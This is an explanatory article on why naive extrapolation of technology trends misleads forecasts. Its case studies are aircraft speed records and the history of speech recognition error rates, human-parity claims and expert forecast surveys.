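# Why extrapolating past technological progress misleads forecasts of future capabilities

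## What it means to extrapolate a technology trend

Forecasters extrapolate a technology trend by taking a quantity with a record of past measurements, such as the number of components on a chip or the top speed of aircraft, working out how fast it has been changing, and assuming that it will keep changing in the same way. The method appeals to them largely because it takes little effort and little knowledge of the technology itself. Many well-known forecasts of the 1990s and 2000s use it, and most can now be checked because their dates have passed. Some badly overestimated or underestimated progress, while others were more accurate than the judgement of people who knew the field well.

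### The four steps

To forecast from a trend, a forecaster first chooses a metric, the quantity to measure and project. The forecaster then fits a curve to the metric's past values and extends it to a future date. The time until that date is the forecast's horizon. Finally, the forecaster infers a capability from the extended curve, for example that computers will understand speech if chips become a thousand times faster. This capability is the target, which is what the forecast is meant to predict. Often nobody measures the target, so the metric serves as a proxy for it.

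Naive extrapolation means projecting a trend forward without a model of what produces it, or without saying how uncertain the projection is. The argument against it is that an error at any one of four steps can spoil the forecast, even if the other three are done carefully. The metric may combine things that should be measured separately. The curve may be the wrong kind, even if it fits the data closely. Whatever drove the improvement may stop a year after the data end. And the metric may improve exactly as projected without the capability arriving, because the capability also depended on something else.

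### How small choices change the answer

Many technology metrics follow an exponential trend, which means they grow or shrink by a constant percentage per period. The pace of growth is usually stated as a doubling time. A quantity with a doubling time of 24 months doubles ten times in 20 years and grows by a factor of about 1,000. If the doubling time is 18 months, it doubles a little over 13 times and grows by a factor of about 10,000.

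Sources disagree about the doubling period in Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Sullivan (1996), in the mailing-list post *PREDICTION: Naive extrapolation*, wrote that the period was originally 12 months and that 18 had since become the usual figure. *The Perils of Extrapolation* (Frase, 2011) quotes the science fiction writer Charles Stross, who gives 24 months for Moore's 1965 statement. Over five years, the gap between the 18- and 24-month versions is modest, a factor of about 10 against a factor of about 6. Over 20 years, doubling every 12 months gives a factor of about a million, a thousand times more than doubling every 24 months. Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, says exponential forecasts commonly fail this way, because a small error in the rate becomes a very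 large error in the end state.

A forecast also depends on the scale used to plot the trend. Suppose a machine gets 40% of its answers wrong, and 20% eight years later. On an ordinary scale, a straight line through these two points falls by 2.5 percentage points a year and reaches zero after eight more years. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, a straight line through the same points means the error rate halves every eight years. It is 10% after eight more years and 5% eight years after that, and it never reaches zero.

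Extra data would be of limited help. In year four, halfway through the record, the straight line is at 30% and the halving curve is at 28.3%. Test noise can easily hide that 1.7-point difference, but by year 16 the two are ten points apart.

Forecasters can also choose from more than two curves. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, sorts the growth curves in the literature it covers into exponential growth, experience curves (which tie improvement to accumulated production) and a large family of S-shaped curves. *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes* (Murthy and Staib, 1984) compared eight models for a single series.

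### The S-curve

An S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off at a limit. Its standard formula is

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the limit, k is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, the date at which y reaches half of L. Before the midpoint each year adds more than the last, and after it each year adds less. The same curve comes out of a rule for the speed of growth:

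dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L)

The term k · y alone gives exponential growth, and the bracket scales that growth down as y approaches the limit. When y is 1% of the limit, the bracket equals 0.99, so growth runs at 99% of the exponential pace. The bracket falls to 0.5 when y is half the limit and to zero when y reaches it.

Early on, then, the brake hardly acts, and measurements from that period hold hardly any information about it. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and would double every period if nothing held it back:

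| Periods elapsed | No limit | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three periods, the values in the three columns are within about 7% of one another, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. After ten periods, the largest value is eleven times the smallest.

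Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that early data can fail to reveal an S-curve's limit even when the data contain no noise. They construct S-curves that grow purely exponentially until they reach half their limit. Before that point, curves with different limits coincide exactly, so no number of perfect measurements could tell them apart. Something similar can happen when a technology's first users differ from everyone else, because sales to enthusiasts then don't indicate how many other people will ever buy it.

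Their remedy is to learn as much as possible about the process behind the curve. To illustrate it, they drew five noisy points from the first half of an S-curve with a limit of 1, estimated the limit from those points, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. This is fairly mild support for the remedy. They began by assuming that the limit lay between 0 and 2, and real forecasters seldom start with a range centered on the right answer. The individual estimates also scattered slightly more when the growth rate was known.

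No growth goes on forever, but fitting an S-curve to every trend introduces a bias of its own. Sandberg and colleagues find that S-curves fitted too early tend to put the midpoint close to the present and the limit near twice the current level. They see the results in decades of premature forecasts of peak oil and in early forecasts of Covid-19 cases. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) explains that the fit is too uncertain to use when there is little data, and becomes good only after most of the development has already happened.

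To straighten a logistic curve, *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) recommends plotting y/(L − y), the part already reached divided by the part left before the limit L. This ratio grows exponentially throughout, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The method suits market shares, which by definition cannot exceed 100%. For speed or computing power, L is unknown, and the forecaster has to assume a value for it before drawing the graph.

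### Travel speed, from running to orbit

In *Future Shock* (1970), a best-seller about the strain of rapid change, the journalist Alvin Toffler used the speed of travel as evidence that technology was accelerating. His series, as Luu summarises it, starts with human running. *The Fantastic Spurt in Technology*, a textbook adaptation of the passage, lists camel caravans at 8 mph in 6000 BC and chariots at about 20 mph in 1600 BC. Steam locomotives reached 100 mph in the 1880s. Aeroplanes passed 400 mph in 1938 and twice that speed 20 years later. In the 1960s rocket planes approached 4,000 mph and astronauts circled the Earth at 18,000 mph. Toffler wrote that the line on a graph would "leap vertically off the page".

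Toffler gave no growth rate and left readers to extend the trend themselves. One paragraph of his book supports two very different projections. A reader who starts from 400 mph in 1938 and ends with 18,000 mph in 1961, the year of the first crewed orbit, finds that speed doubles about every four years and projects that people will travel at roughly 11 million mph by 2000. A reader who uses only Toffler's aeroplanes of 1938 and 1958 gets a doubling time of 20 years and projects about 3,400 mph in 2000.

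Andrew Curry, in *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (2020), objects that Toffler's series of transport speeds does not compare like with like, and that Toffler could have seen this in 1970. The objection is fair, because the caravan figure is an average over a long journey, the early locomotive figure is a top speed, and the last figure is for a space capsule coasting in orbit with a few trained people aboard.

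Nine years before Toffler, G. Harry Stine, in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), had extended much the same series and put a date on the result. Stine was a former rocket engineer, and he reports one striking success. Officers at the US Air Force's research office drew the speed curve in 1953, he writes, and concluded from it that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957. Sputnik did so that October. (The account is Stine's own, from after the event.)

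On ordinary scales, Stine's speed curve looked flat until recent times and then shot up. On a logarithmic speed scale, an exponential trend would have been a straight line, but this one still bent upward, even when he also changed the time scale. Unlike an exponential, a curve that grows faster than exponentially can become infinite at a finite date. Stine extended his curve and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982".

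This is odd because Stine had already seen how the curve came about. He observed that trains, ships and aeroplanes had each sped up sharply and then levelled off, and that the combined curve kept climbing only because a new kind of vehicle took over each time. Stross, in the passages Frase quotes, describes the same pattern of overlapping S-curves that together resemble one ever-steeper curve. Extending the combined curve therefore means assuming that the next vehicle will arrive on schedule. Stine admitted that he had no idea what it would be, but he reasoned from the rising curve that a breakthrough had to be coming.

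The official airspeed record is a cleaner metric, because it covers only crewed aircraft that take off under their own power, but the forecast still depends on which years are chosen. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* puts the average gain at 16 mph a year until the mid-1950s and at 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The record was 822 mph in 1955, and adding 16 mph a year would have given a forecast of about 1,160 mph for 1976. In 1965 it was 2,070 mph, and adding 129 mph a year would have given about 3,500 mph. The Lockheed SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, set the actual 1976 record of 2,193 mph, which still stands. The first forecast was too low by almost half, and the second was too high by more than half.

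Changes in engine type explain the shape of the trend in aircraft speed records. Propeller blades lose efficiency when their tips approach the speed of sound, so *Innovation in Civil Jet Aviation* (2006) treats subsonic tips as a requirement. The piston-engine record of 469 mph, set in 1939, stood for 30 years, but a jet had reached 606 mph by 1945. Jets have limits too, including the heat that the combustion chamber can withstand and a trade-off between exhaust speed and thrust, though better materials and cooling can push these back. Astral Codex Ten's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) counts three or four such generations of technology and says the series ended because the last type of engine was near its limit and there was no economic or regulatory will to develop a better one.

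In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane released from a bomber in flight, flew at 4,519 mph, twice the record that the SR-71 would set nine years later. Engineers knew how to fly faster than the SR-71, but passengers saw little of this progress. In *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, the UN's climate panel expected the civil fleet's average speed to stay at around 500 knots, or 575 mph, for the next 50 years.

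None of this shows that a steep trend is about to stop. Astral Codex Ten makes this point against people who expect AI progress to level off soon, arguing that every such curve must bend eventually but not necessarily now.

### Questions for each forecast

Four questions help to find where a trend forecast is weak.

1. Does the metric track the target? The airspeed record rose until 1976, but airliners today fly at about the speed of the first generation of jet airliners. A perfect forecast of the record would have misled anyone who wanted to know how long it would take to cross the Atlantic.

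2. Does the mechanism persist? Somebody has to say what has been producing the improvement and why it should continue over the whole horizon. If the answer is that a new engine will come along, the forecast depends on an invention that nobody has made yet.

3. How long is the record compared with the horizon? For a trend about which the forecaster knows nothing else, Astral Codex Ten suggests expecting it to last about as long again as it already has. Sandberg and colleagues urge caution with this kind of reasoning, and the airspeed record shows why. In 1965 the fast pace was about ten years old, and it ended almost at once.

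4. Did the forecaster give an error range? Statisticians can estimate one from a method's past errors, and without it nobody can tell whether a miss by a factor of two was within reason. Toffler gave no range. Stine did allow for some uncertainty about 1982, but only in one direction: he thought that infinite speed might come sooner.

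## Speech recognition accuracy: a rise, a plateau and two wrong forecasts

Speech recognition has a longer public test record than most computer abilities. People used this record to make two opposite forecasts, and neither held up well. In the early 1990s, many researchers expected that small improvements to existing systems would close the gap with human listeners. In 2010, a widely read essay declared that progress had ended far short of that level. Both forecasts depended on the underlying method staying the same, but it changed around 2012.

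### How the errors are counted

Nearly all of this record uses one metric, word error rate. A tester lines up the machine's transcript with a reference transcript, which is a careful written record of what the speaker said. The tester then counts the words the machine got wrong (substitutions, S), the words it left out (deletions, D) and the words it added (insertions, I). If the speaker said N words,

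word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is the number of errors in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says "it is hard to recognize speech" and a machine writes "it is hard to wreck a nice beach", the machine has replaced two words and added two. That is four errors in six spoken words, a rate of 67%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%; for "recognize speech" alone, it is 200%. Journalists who write about "accuracy" usually mean 100% minus the word error rate, so 80% accuracy is a 20% error rate.

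Word error rate counts every word equally, regardless of its importance. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), a post by the speech researcher Awni Hannun, gives the example "let's meet up Tuesday". The transcriptions "let's meet Tuesday" and "let's meet up today" both have a word error rate of 25%, but only the second changes the day of the meeting.

### One test after another

The US government drove much of the early testing. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for collections of recorded speech, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used them to evaluate speech recognition systems. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) lists the collections in order, starting with Resource Management, a 1988 set of naval database queries, read aloud, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Sentences read from the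 Wall Street Journal came next, then broadcast news, then telephone conversations, each harder for machines than the one before.

On each test the error rate started high and fell. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports that error on Resource Management dropped from about 20% to 3.6% in roughly four years. Error rates jumped back up when researchers moved on to other tests. A system that was among the best on Wall Street Journal sentences got about 67% of the words wrong on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers about a set topic. By 1996, more training data and better modelling had brought that down to roughly 40%.

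A forecaster in 1991 could have calculated that error on Resource Management was halving about every 20 months and would reach the human rate of 0.1% around 1999. That human rate came from a single listener, who missed 3 of 2,561 words. Even if the forecast had been correct, it would not have shown how well machines would recognize speech in a telephone call. Speech researchers kept the results of different tests separate, so they had several falling error curves and no obvious way to combine them, whereas Toffler's speed series joined different kinds of vehicles into one rising curve.

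Lippmann's comparison of people with the best machine on each test shows how much the gap varied:

| Material | Best machine error | Human error | Machine errors per human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits (share of strings wrong) | 0.72% | 0.009% | 80 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 5% | 1.6% | 3 |
| Resource Management | 3.6% | 0.1% | 36 |
| Business news, read into a close microphone | 6.6% | 0.4% | about 16 |
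| Switchboard | 43% | 4% | 11 |

The comparison somewhat favors the machines, because no single system could have produced all the scores in the machine column. Some of the human scores also overstate human accuracy, because experimenters sometimes let several listeners vote on each word.

Switchboard was so hard largely because of the way people talk when they aren't reading. In one experiment Lippmann describes, people held a conversation and later read out a transcript of it. The machine got 52.6% of the words wrong in the conversation and 28.8% in the reading, although the words were the same.

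### The dispute over method

In *Speech Recognition Technology*, Levinson (1995) describes an argument among speech researchers at a US National Academy of Sciences colloquium. He asked the speakers how their best laboratory systems compared with people. They and many others in the room answered that the machines' error rates were only about ten times those of people, and that the systems that eventually matched people would be much like the ones they already had.

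Those systems used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. The computer searches for the sequence of words most likely to have produced the recording. Levinson thought that refining these models would never produce a machine able to follow ordinary conversation. He compared the approach to Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the planets moved on circles upon circles around the Earth. By adding more circles, astronomers could predict the planets' positions better than the first crude versions of the correct theory did, so better predictions didn't prove that their theory was right. He also borrowed the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's image of a man who tries to reach the moon by climbing a tree and can report steady progress until he gets to the top.

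Levinson argued that researchers should put meaning first, because a machine that understood the message would get the words right as a by-product. In 1995, he expected improvements to come "painfully slowly", with human-level recognition everywhere in 40 to 50 years, between 2035 and 2045.

His colleagues' factor of ten was about right for Switchboard, as Lippmann's table shows, and too small for several easier tests. But the word "only" was misleading, because nobody could tell how long a tenfold cut would take without knowing how fast error rates fell on that kind of speech. At the pace of improvement on Resource Management, it would have taken between five and six years. On Switchboard, the best error rate fell from 43% in 1996 to 5.8% on a later set of calls in 2016, a cut of a little over sevenfold in 20 years.

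### How much speech a machine would need

The speech researcher Roger Moore (not the Moore of Moore's law) tried to work out that speed in terms of data in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003). He started from published results for broadcast news. A system trained on 8 hours of speech got 26.4% of words wrong, and with 140 hours it got 21.0% wrong. The results lay close to a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic scale for hours, and each tenfold increase in training speech removed about 4.3 percentage points of error.

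At that rate, removing the last 21 points would take nearly five more tenfold increases in data, from 140 hours to almost 10 million. The most favorable result Moore extrapolated reached zero errors at 600,000 hours. He estimated that a ten-year-old child has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000. A machine trained on the child's 10,000 hours would still get between 10% and 20% of words wrong, and one with almost no errors would need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of speech. Moore concluded that more data alone would not be a satisfactory solution and that researchers needed a different approach that would cut errors more with each tenfold increase in data.

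His totals depend heavily on his choices. He extrapolated to zero error, which people don't achieve either. If he had aimed for 4%, the human error rate then usually quoted for telephone conversation, the same line would have reached it at about 1.1 million hours instead of 10 million. The shape of the curve matters as much. If each tenfold increase in hours removes a constant percentage of the remaining errors, rather than a constant number of percentage points, 10 million hours still leaves an error rate of about 9%.

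Later systems supported Moore's call for a steeper line. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes an IBM system that reached a word error rate of 5.5% on Switchboard after training on 1,975 hours of speech. For that much training data, Moore's main trend lines give 12% to 16% on broadcast news, which is usually easier to recognize than Switchboard.

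But the data also grew, to quantities that Moore had called fantastic. *A comparative analysis of pretrained Wav2Vec XLSR-53 and Whisper-Small models* reports that OpenAI trained its Whisper recognizer on 680,000 hours of audio. The University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that a later version was trained on more than 500 years of speech, or about 4.4 million hours. Both figures fall within Moore's range, though partly by luck, since Whisper handles many languages and he was writing about one task in one language. Still, the extrapolation he offered as proof that adding data was a dead end turned out to be a fair estimate of how much data engineers would use.

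### The claim that accuracy stopped at 80%

Fortner (2010), in *Rest in Peas*, concluded from the same record that speech recognition was dead. He wrote that accuracy had "topped out at 80%" in 2001 and that neither more data nor more computing power had made any difference since. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University checked again in 2006 and found no change. People reach up to 98% accuracy. Fortner argued that sound alone doesn't carry enough information to identify words reliably, so a machine would first have to understand language, and that the approach of the previous two decades could go no further.

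Within weeks, *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, a post on Jeff Atwood's popular programming blog Coding Horror, repeated the claim. The 2015 paper *Implementation and Evaluation of multimodal input/output channels for task-based industrial robot programming* still said that accuracy had stalled at 80% until Google released voice search.

Fortner credits his graph to NIST's benchmark history. The 80% is therefore a 20% word error rate on one kind of test, telephone conversation. In the reader discussion of *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, one commenter pointed out that the graph showed only one of several lines in the original NIST chart, and that its last point was over eight years old. Another commenter attributed the graph to an open-source recognizer well behind the commercial ones, which conflicts with Fortner's own credit. Fortner did mention that machines did far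 better on restricted topics such as numbers, but his headline claim was about speech recognition as a whole.

He also took the end of testing as a sign that the field had given up. He gives 2002 as the last year in which NIST measured conversational speech, but NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page lists further tests of telephone conversation in 2003 and 2004. The agency then tested recordings of meetings until 2009. An apparent plateau on a chart can result from a lack of new test results.

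The rise he describes, like the plateau, mixes kinds of speech that the testers had kept separate. He goes from the dictation programs of the 1980s straight to a recognizer with a 90% error rate in 1993, but in 1991 the best systems had an error rate of 3.6% on the Resource Management test.

In Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, replied that an accuracy figure is meaningless without a well-defined context and that tuned systems on narrow tasks were getting into the high 90s. He also said that the attacks of September 11, 2001 had redirected funding, and that DARPA had started a large program to interpret speech and text in several languages, mostly for homeland security. Language researchers disputed a second 80% figure in the essay, which Fortner gave for parsers, programs that break sentences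 into their grammatical parts. According to the reply quoted in the reader discussion, good parsers reach 88% to 95%.

The gap between human and machine accuracy was still real. *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review*, from January 2010, reported that people made between one and two orders of magnitude fewer errors than machines on most tasks, a gap no smaller than in Lippmann's 1997 figures. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* interpreted Fortner as writing mainly about stalled research, and on that generous reading he had noticed something real. His mistake was to assume that the plateau would continue indefinitely, which is as much an extrapolation as assuming that a rise will continue, and needs the same justification. Pieraccini's vaguer forecast, that some smart kid at a university would figure out a smarter recipe, proved more accurate.

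### What ended the plateau

Older speech recognizers used combinations of bell curves to score how well each short slice of sound matched each speech sound. *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) recounts that, from 2012, researchers used deep neural networks for this scoring instead and clearly outperformed the earlier systems. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting large numbers of internal weights until its outputs match the examples it is given.

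Levinson's colleagues deserve part of the credit, because the first neural recognizers kept the hidden Markov model for stringing the slices together, and IBM's 2017 system still used its states. One of the colloquium papers had also discussed neural networks as a possibility. Levinson had said that a change was needed, but the one that came was not the one he wanted. Engineers kept training machines to transcribe, and meaning became the central problem only later, if at all.

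Xiong and colleagues write that the basic structures had long been well known but had only recently come to dominate. In *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, Hannun (2021) attributes their success to very large collections of transcribed speech, the rapid progress of graphics processors, and better learning algorithms and network designs.

In IBM's experiments, one network design got 11.4% of Switchboard words wrong after training on 300 hours of speech and 9.2% after about 2,000, so nearly seven times the data removed about a fifth of the errors. Further gains came from deeper networks, from feeding the network several descriptions of the same sound, and from combining models. Training one of these networks took about two weeks on a single graphics processor.

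Saon and colleagues report that the error rate on Switchboard fell from 14% to 8.0%, then 6.6%, then 5.8%, within a few years. Comparing these figures with Fortner's 20% overstates the progress, because the Switchboard calls they used are fairly easy. NIST's test from 2002, the year Fortner thought the measurements had ended, is a fairer comparison. In 2017, a single IBM model had an error rate of 10.7% on that test, about half the rate Fortner had taken for the limit.

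### Human parity on Switchboard

In October 2016 Xiong and colleagues, all at Microsoft, announced that their system had reached human parity. They had found that the widely quoted 4% human error rate for telephone conversation came from a personal communication whose origin nobody could trace, so they measured the rate again. Microsoft already sent recordings every week to a commercial transcription company, where one person typed and a second corrected. One week the researchers added the NIST test calls to the batch without comment.

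IBM doubted the result and hired its own transcribers. Three people typed out the calls, spending 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of audio, and a senior colleague checked their work. CallHome, the other half of the test, consists of calls between friends and relatives.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system (2016) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
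| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system (2017) | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's lead on Switchboard was about 21 words out of 21,400, which is smaller than the differences among IBM's transcribers. On CallHome the two human error rates are far apart, mostly because Microsoft's transcribers left out many more words. Microsoft's transcribers were doing routine commercial work, while IBM's were taking unusual care. Either is a defensible standard, but the system reached human parity only by Microsoft's.

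Saon and colleagues made the more damaging objection that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations, and that neural networks are good at memorizing voices. They called parity "a distant dream" on CallHome, where the style of talk also differed from the training data. Microsoft's journal version, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2017), has a more careful title and concludes that machines are approximating parity, given enough matching training data.

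In a 2017 post, Hannun compared the claim to testing a self-driving car in one town on a sunny day without traffic. The Switchboard speakers were native English speakers, mostly American, recorded on separate channels with little background noise. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) also notes that the only ground truth for a conversation is another human transcript. Both sides in the contest were therefore scored against the work of people who make mistakes too.

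In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues paid a professional linguist to correct the benchmark's reference transcripts. Most of the corrections undid an automatic step that had expanded every contraction, so that "I'm" became "I am" whatever the speaker had said. The researchers also rescored IBM's latest research system, which had a published record error rate of 4.3%. The corrected transcripts lowered its error rate to 2.7%, and changing how sounds such as "uh-huh" were scored lowered it to 2.3%. Nearly half of the errors in the record result had therefore come from the reference transcripts and the scoring rules.

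Against the corrected key, the two best human transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, so the research system beat them comfortably, although it received the calls already cut into short pieces and most of the speakers were still in its training data. Whether commercial recognizers match the human services depends on the metric. The best recognizer matched them on word error rate. But people mostly err by leaving words out, and on the share of written words that are correct, which ignores omissions, the human services reached about 97% and every commercial recognizer scored slightly lower.

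### Accuracy by noise, accent, speakers and language

In January 2025 the University of Zurich reported that machines could now outperform people at recognizing speech in noisy conditions. The report was based on *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024), published the previous November. Patman and Chodroff played English sentences to native British listeners and to two families of recognizers, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's wav2vec 2.0. The sentences were mixed with either steady static or pub noise, and some of the speakers wore cotton face masks. The listeners did better than every recognizer except the largest and newest Whisper, which matched them in pub noise and beat them in all other conditions.

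Listeners heard each sentence without context, one of the main things people rely on to understand speech. When they missed something, they tended to write down a fragment, while Whisper's errors tended to be complete, grammatical sentences with wrong information in them. An invented phrase is much harder for a reader to spot than a gap, and word error rate doesn't reflect that.

Results for foreign accents are similar but weaker. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) tested four recognizers on people speaking a second language and found that Whisper matched or outperformed human listeners. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* later summarized this finding, adding that it held only for the large version of Whisper and only when the speech was fairly loud compared with the noise. It also reported that room echo alone adds 2 to 16 percentage points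 to Whisper's error rate, depending on the size of the model.

Switchboard can't show how well machines transcribe several people talking at once, because each speaker had a separate channel. The pub noise test is probably the closest of these tests to a room full of voices, and Whisper lost its lead in it.

Error rates are much higher outside English and a few other widely spoken languages. On recordings of Telugu, a southern Indian language, with added background noise, a small Whisper model got 14% of the words wrong and a small wav2vec model got nearly 20% wrong. The largest models would probably do better. Eleanor Chodroff, one of the two researchers in the noise study, still sees considerable challenges in almost all languages other than English.

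### Hannun's forecasts for 2030, so far

In August 2021 Hannun published a list of forecasts for the end of the decade and warned that many would prove wrong. Unlike Fortner, he started with what had been driving progress and asked which parts would continue.

He expected machines to do 99% of transcription by 2030, with people checking the results and handling the hard passages. Prices favor that shift. When Faria and colleagues bought transcripts in early 2022, human services charged between $0.79 and $2.75 a minute and automated ones between 2.5 and 16.5 cents. But the price gap is only indirect evidence of market share, and the human services were still in business.

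He also forecast that researchers would stop publishing papers that only report a lower word error rate on a standard test. He reasoned that the two most popular tests were exhausted and that further gains on them no longer made recognizers more useful. Since then, corrections to the reference transcripts have changed the record on Switchboard more than better recognizers have, which supports him. Researchers still use word error rate to study noise and less common languages. But it has always been only loosely related to how much people use speech recognition, since someone can own an excellent recognizer and keep typing. This matters for Ray Kurzweil's forecast that people would dictate most of their text.

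Hannun was partly right about training. He expected recognizers to learn first from huge amounts of untranscribed speech. Wav2vec does this, but Whisper, which did best in the noise tests, learned from audio that came with transcripts. He also expected recognizers to output several possible transcripts instead of one. Faria and colleagues built a version of this and found that the error rate would fall to 0.18% if the system always picked the best transcript, but picking it is the hard part. It is too early to judge his forecasts that, by 2030, most recognition will run on the user's own device and systems will adapt closely to each person.

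Hannun's least accurate forecast was that voice assistants would improve only incrementally. He thought the obstacle, now that assistants could recognize words, was holding a conversation and answering questions on any subject, and he didn't expect anyone to solve that by 2030. He was right about the obstacle, but little more than a year later, chatbots built on large language models were holding long conversations on almost any subject, and people now talk to them aloud. His paper quotes the common saying that forecasters expect too much in the short term and too little in the long term, but here he expected too little over just a couple of years, in his own field.

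## When speech researchers expected their own milestones

Hannun forecast alone, whereas Roger Moore, who had estimated how much speech a machine would need, asked a roomful of his colleagues about the same list of forecasts every six years from 1997 to 2021. The five sets of answers cover the plateau, the arrival of neural networks and the claims of human parity, so they show how experts changed their minds as the pace of progress changed.

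### How the surveys worked

Moore ran the surveys at a workshop on automatic speech recognition that the engineering society IEEE holds every two years. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) describes how he handed out twelve statements, such as "TV closed captioning is automatic and pervasive", and asked people to write the year in which each would come true, or an X for "never". He kept these twelve in every later survey and added others, reaching thirty in 2015. The first answers were so gloomy that attendees agreed not to publish them because they feared how funding agencies might react.

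Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, give the combined results for the original twelve statements:

| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years ahead | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% |

The median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order, is the better summary here because some people were joking. Asked when there would be no more need for speech research, one person in 1997 wrote 1984, and one in 2003 wrote the year 10,000. Moore's first report used averages, which came to 2056 and 2055, and he concluded that the second group was neither more optimistic nor more pessimistic than the first. A few extreme dates hardly affect the medians, which were ten years later in the 2003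 survey than in the 1997 one.

The groups were small and self-selected. Fewer than half of the attendees at the first two workshops returned the form. The 2021 workshop took place online and only 21 people answered, so each person counts for almost 5%. Of those 21, 62% gave their names, compared with 4% to 22% in earlier years. Moore and Marxer take this as a sign that the respondents answered carefully, but it may also mean that mostly confident people replied. The fall in "never" answers to 2% is therefore weak evidence by itself, although it had already begun in 2015 with a larger group.

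On the six-year schedule, the next survey is due in 2027. If the 2021 medians are right, about 40% of the thirty statements will be true by then.

### Dates that moved away

If the 1997 group had been right, the events would have been about seven years away in 2003 and one year away in 2009. Instead, the later groups put them 17 and 19 years away. In the 12 years from 1997 to 2009, the median date moved 18 years later. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that researchers saw progress as slow and that the future was generally no nearer than before.

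Respondents probably chose some of these dates out of habit. In each of the first two surveys, the most common answers were about ten years ahead, and Moore saw strong evidence that people expected most hard problems to be solved a fixed number of years in the future. One respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25. People also favored round numbers. Answers peaked at 2050 in each of the first four surveys, and five of the twelve median answers in the 2021 survey were exactly 2030.

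Habit can't explain why the distance grew from 13 years to 19 and then fell by half. Those changes roughly follow the pace of the technology. In an earlier, 2016 paper with the same main title, Moore and Marxer suggest that confidence returned after 2009 because of deep learning and Apple's 2011 launch of its voice assistant Siri. The experts pushed their dates back after slow years and brought them forward after fast ones, much as if they had extended the recent pace into the future.

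Nobody asked them how they arrived at their dates, and different people attended each time, so this is only an interpretation. It does fit what people in the industry were saying. Speech Technology's *Opening Keynote at Voice Search 2009 Looks to Future of Technology* (2009) quotes a senior Google engineer as saying, "In speech, trends are incremental." He expected gradual progress rather than sudden breakthroughs, about three years before neural networks took over. Long experience didn't seem to help either, as Moore found no correlation in the 2009 survey between people's optimism and their years in the field.

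### Accuracy, method and dictation

The table gives the median date for three of the statements, with the share answering "never" in brackets. Moore added the second and third in 2003.

| Survey | Machines are as accurate as the average human transcriber | Most recognizers have completely abandoned hidden Markov models | People create most text by dictation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2020 (9%) | – | – |
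| 2003 | 2030 (19%) | 2040 (41%) | 2100 (47%) |
| 2009 | 2035 (19%) | 2033 (29%) | never (56%) |
| 2015 | 2030 (4%) | 2025 (9%) | 2050 (21%) |
| 2021 | 2030 (0%) | 2025 (0%) | 2050 (5%) |

The first group's forecast may have been the most accurate. Its date of 2020 falls between 2016, when Microsoft claimed parity, and 2022, when a research system beat human transcription services in a test on telephone calls. The experts in 2009 had twelve more years of evidence, but their median date was 15 years later than the first group's. Most of that evidence came from the plateau, so learning from it made the forecast worse, at least for this kind of speech.

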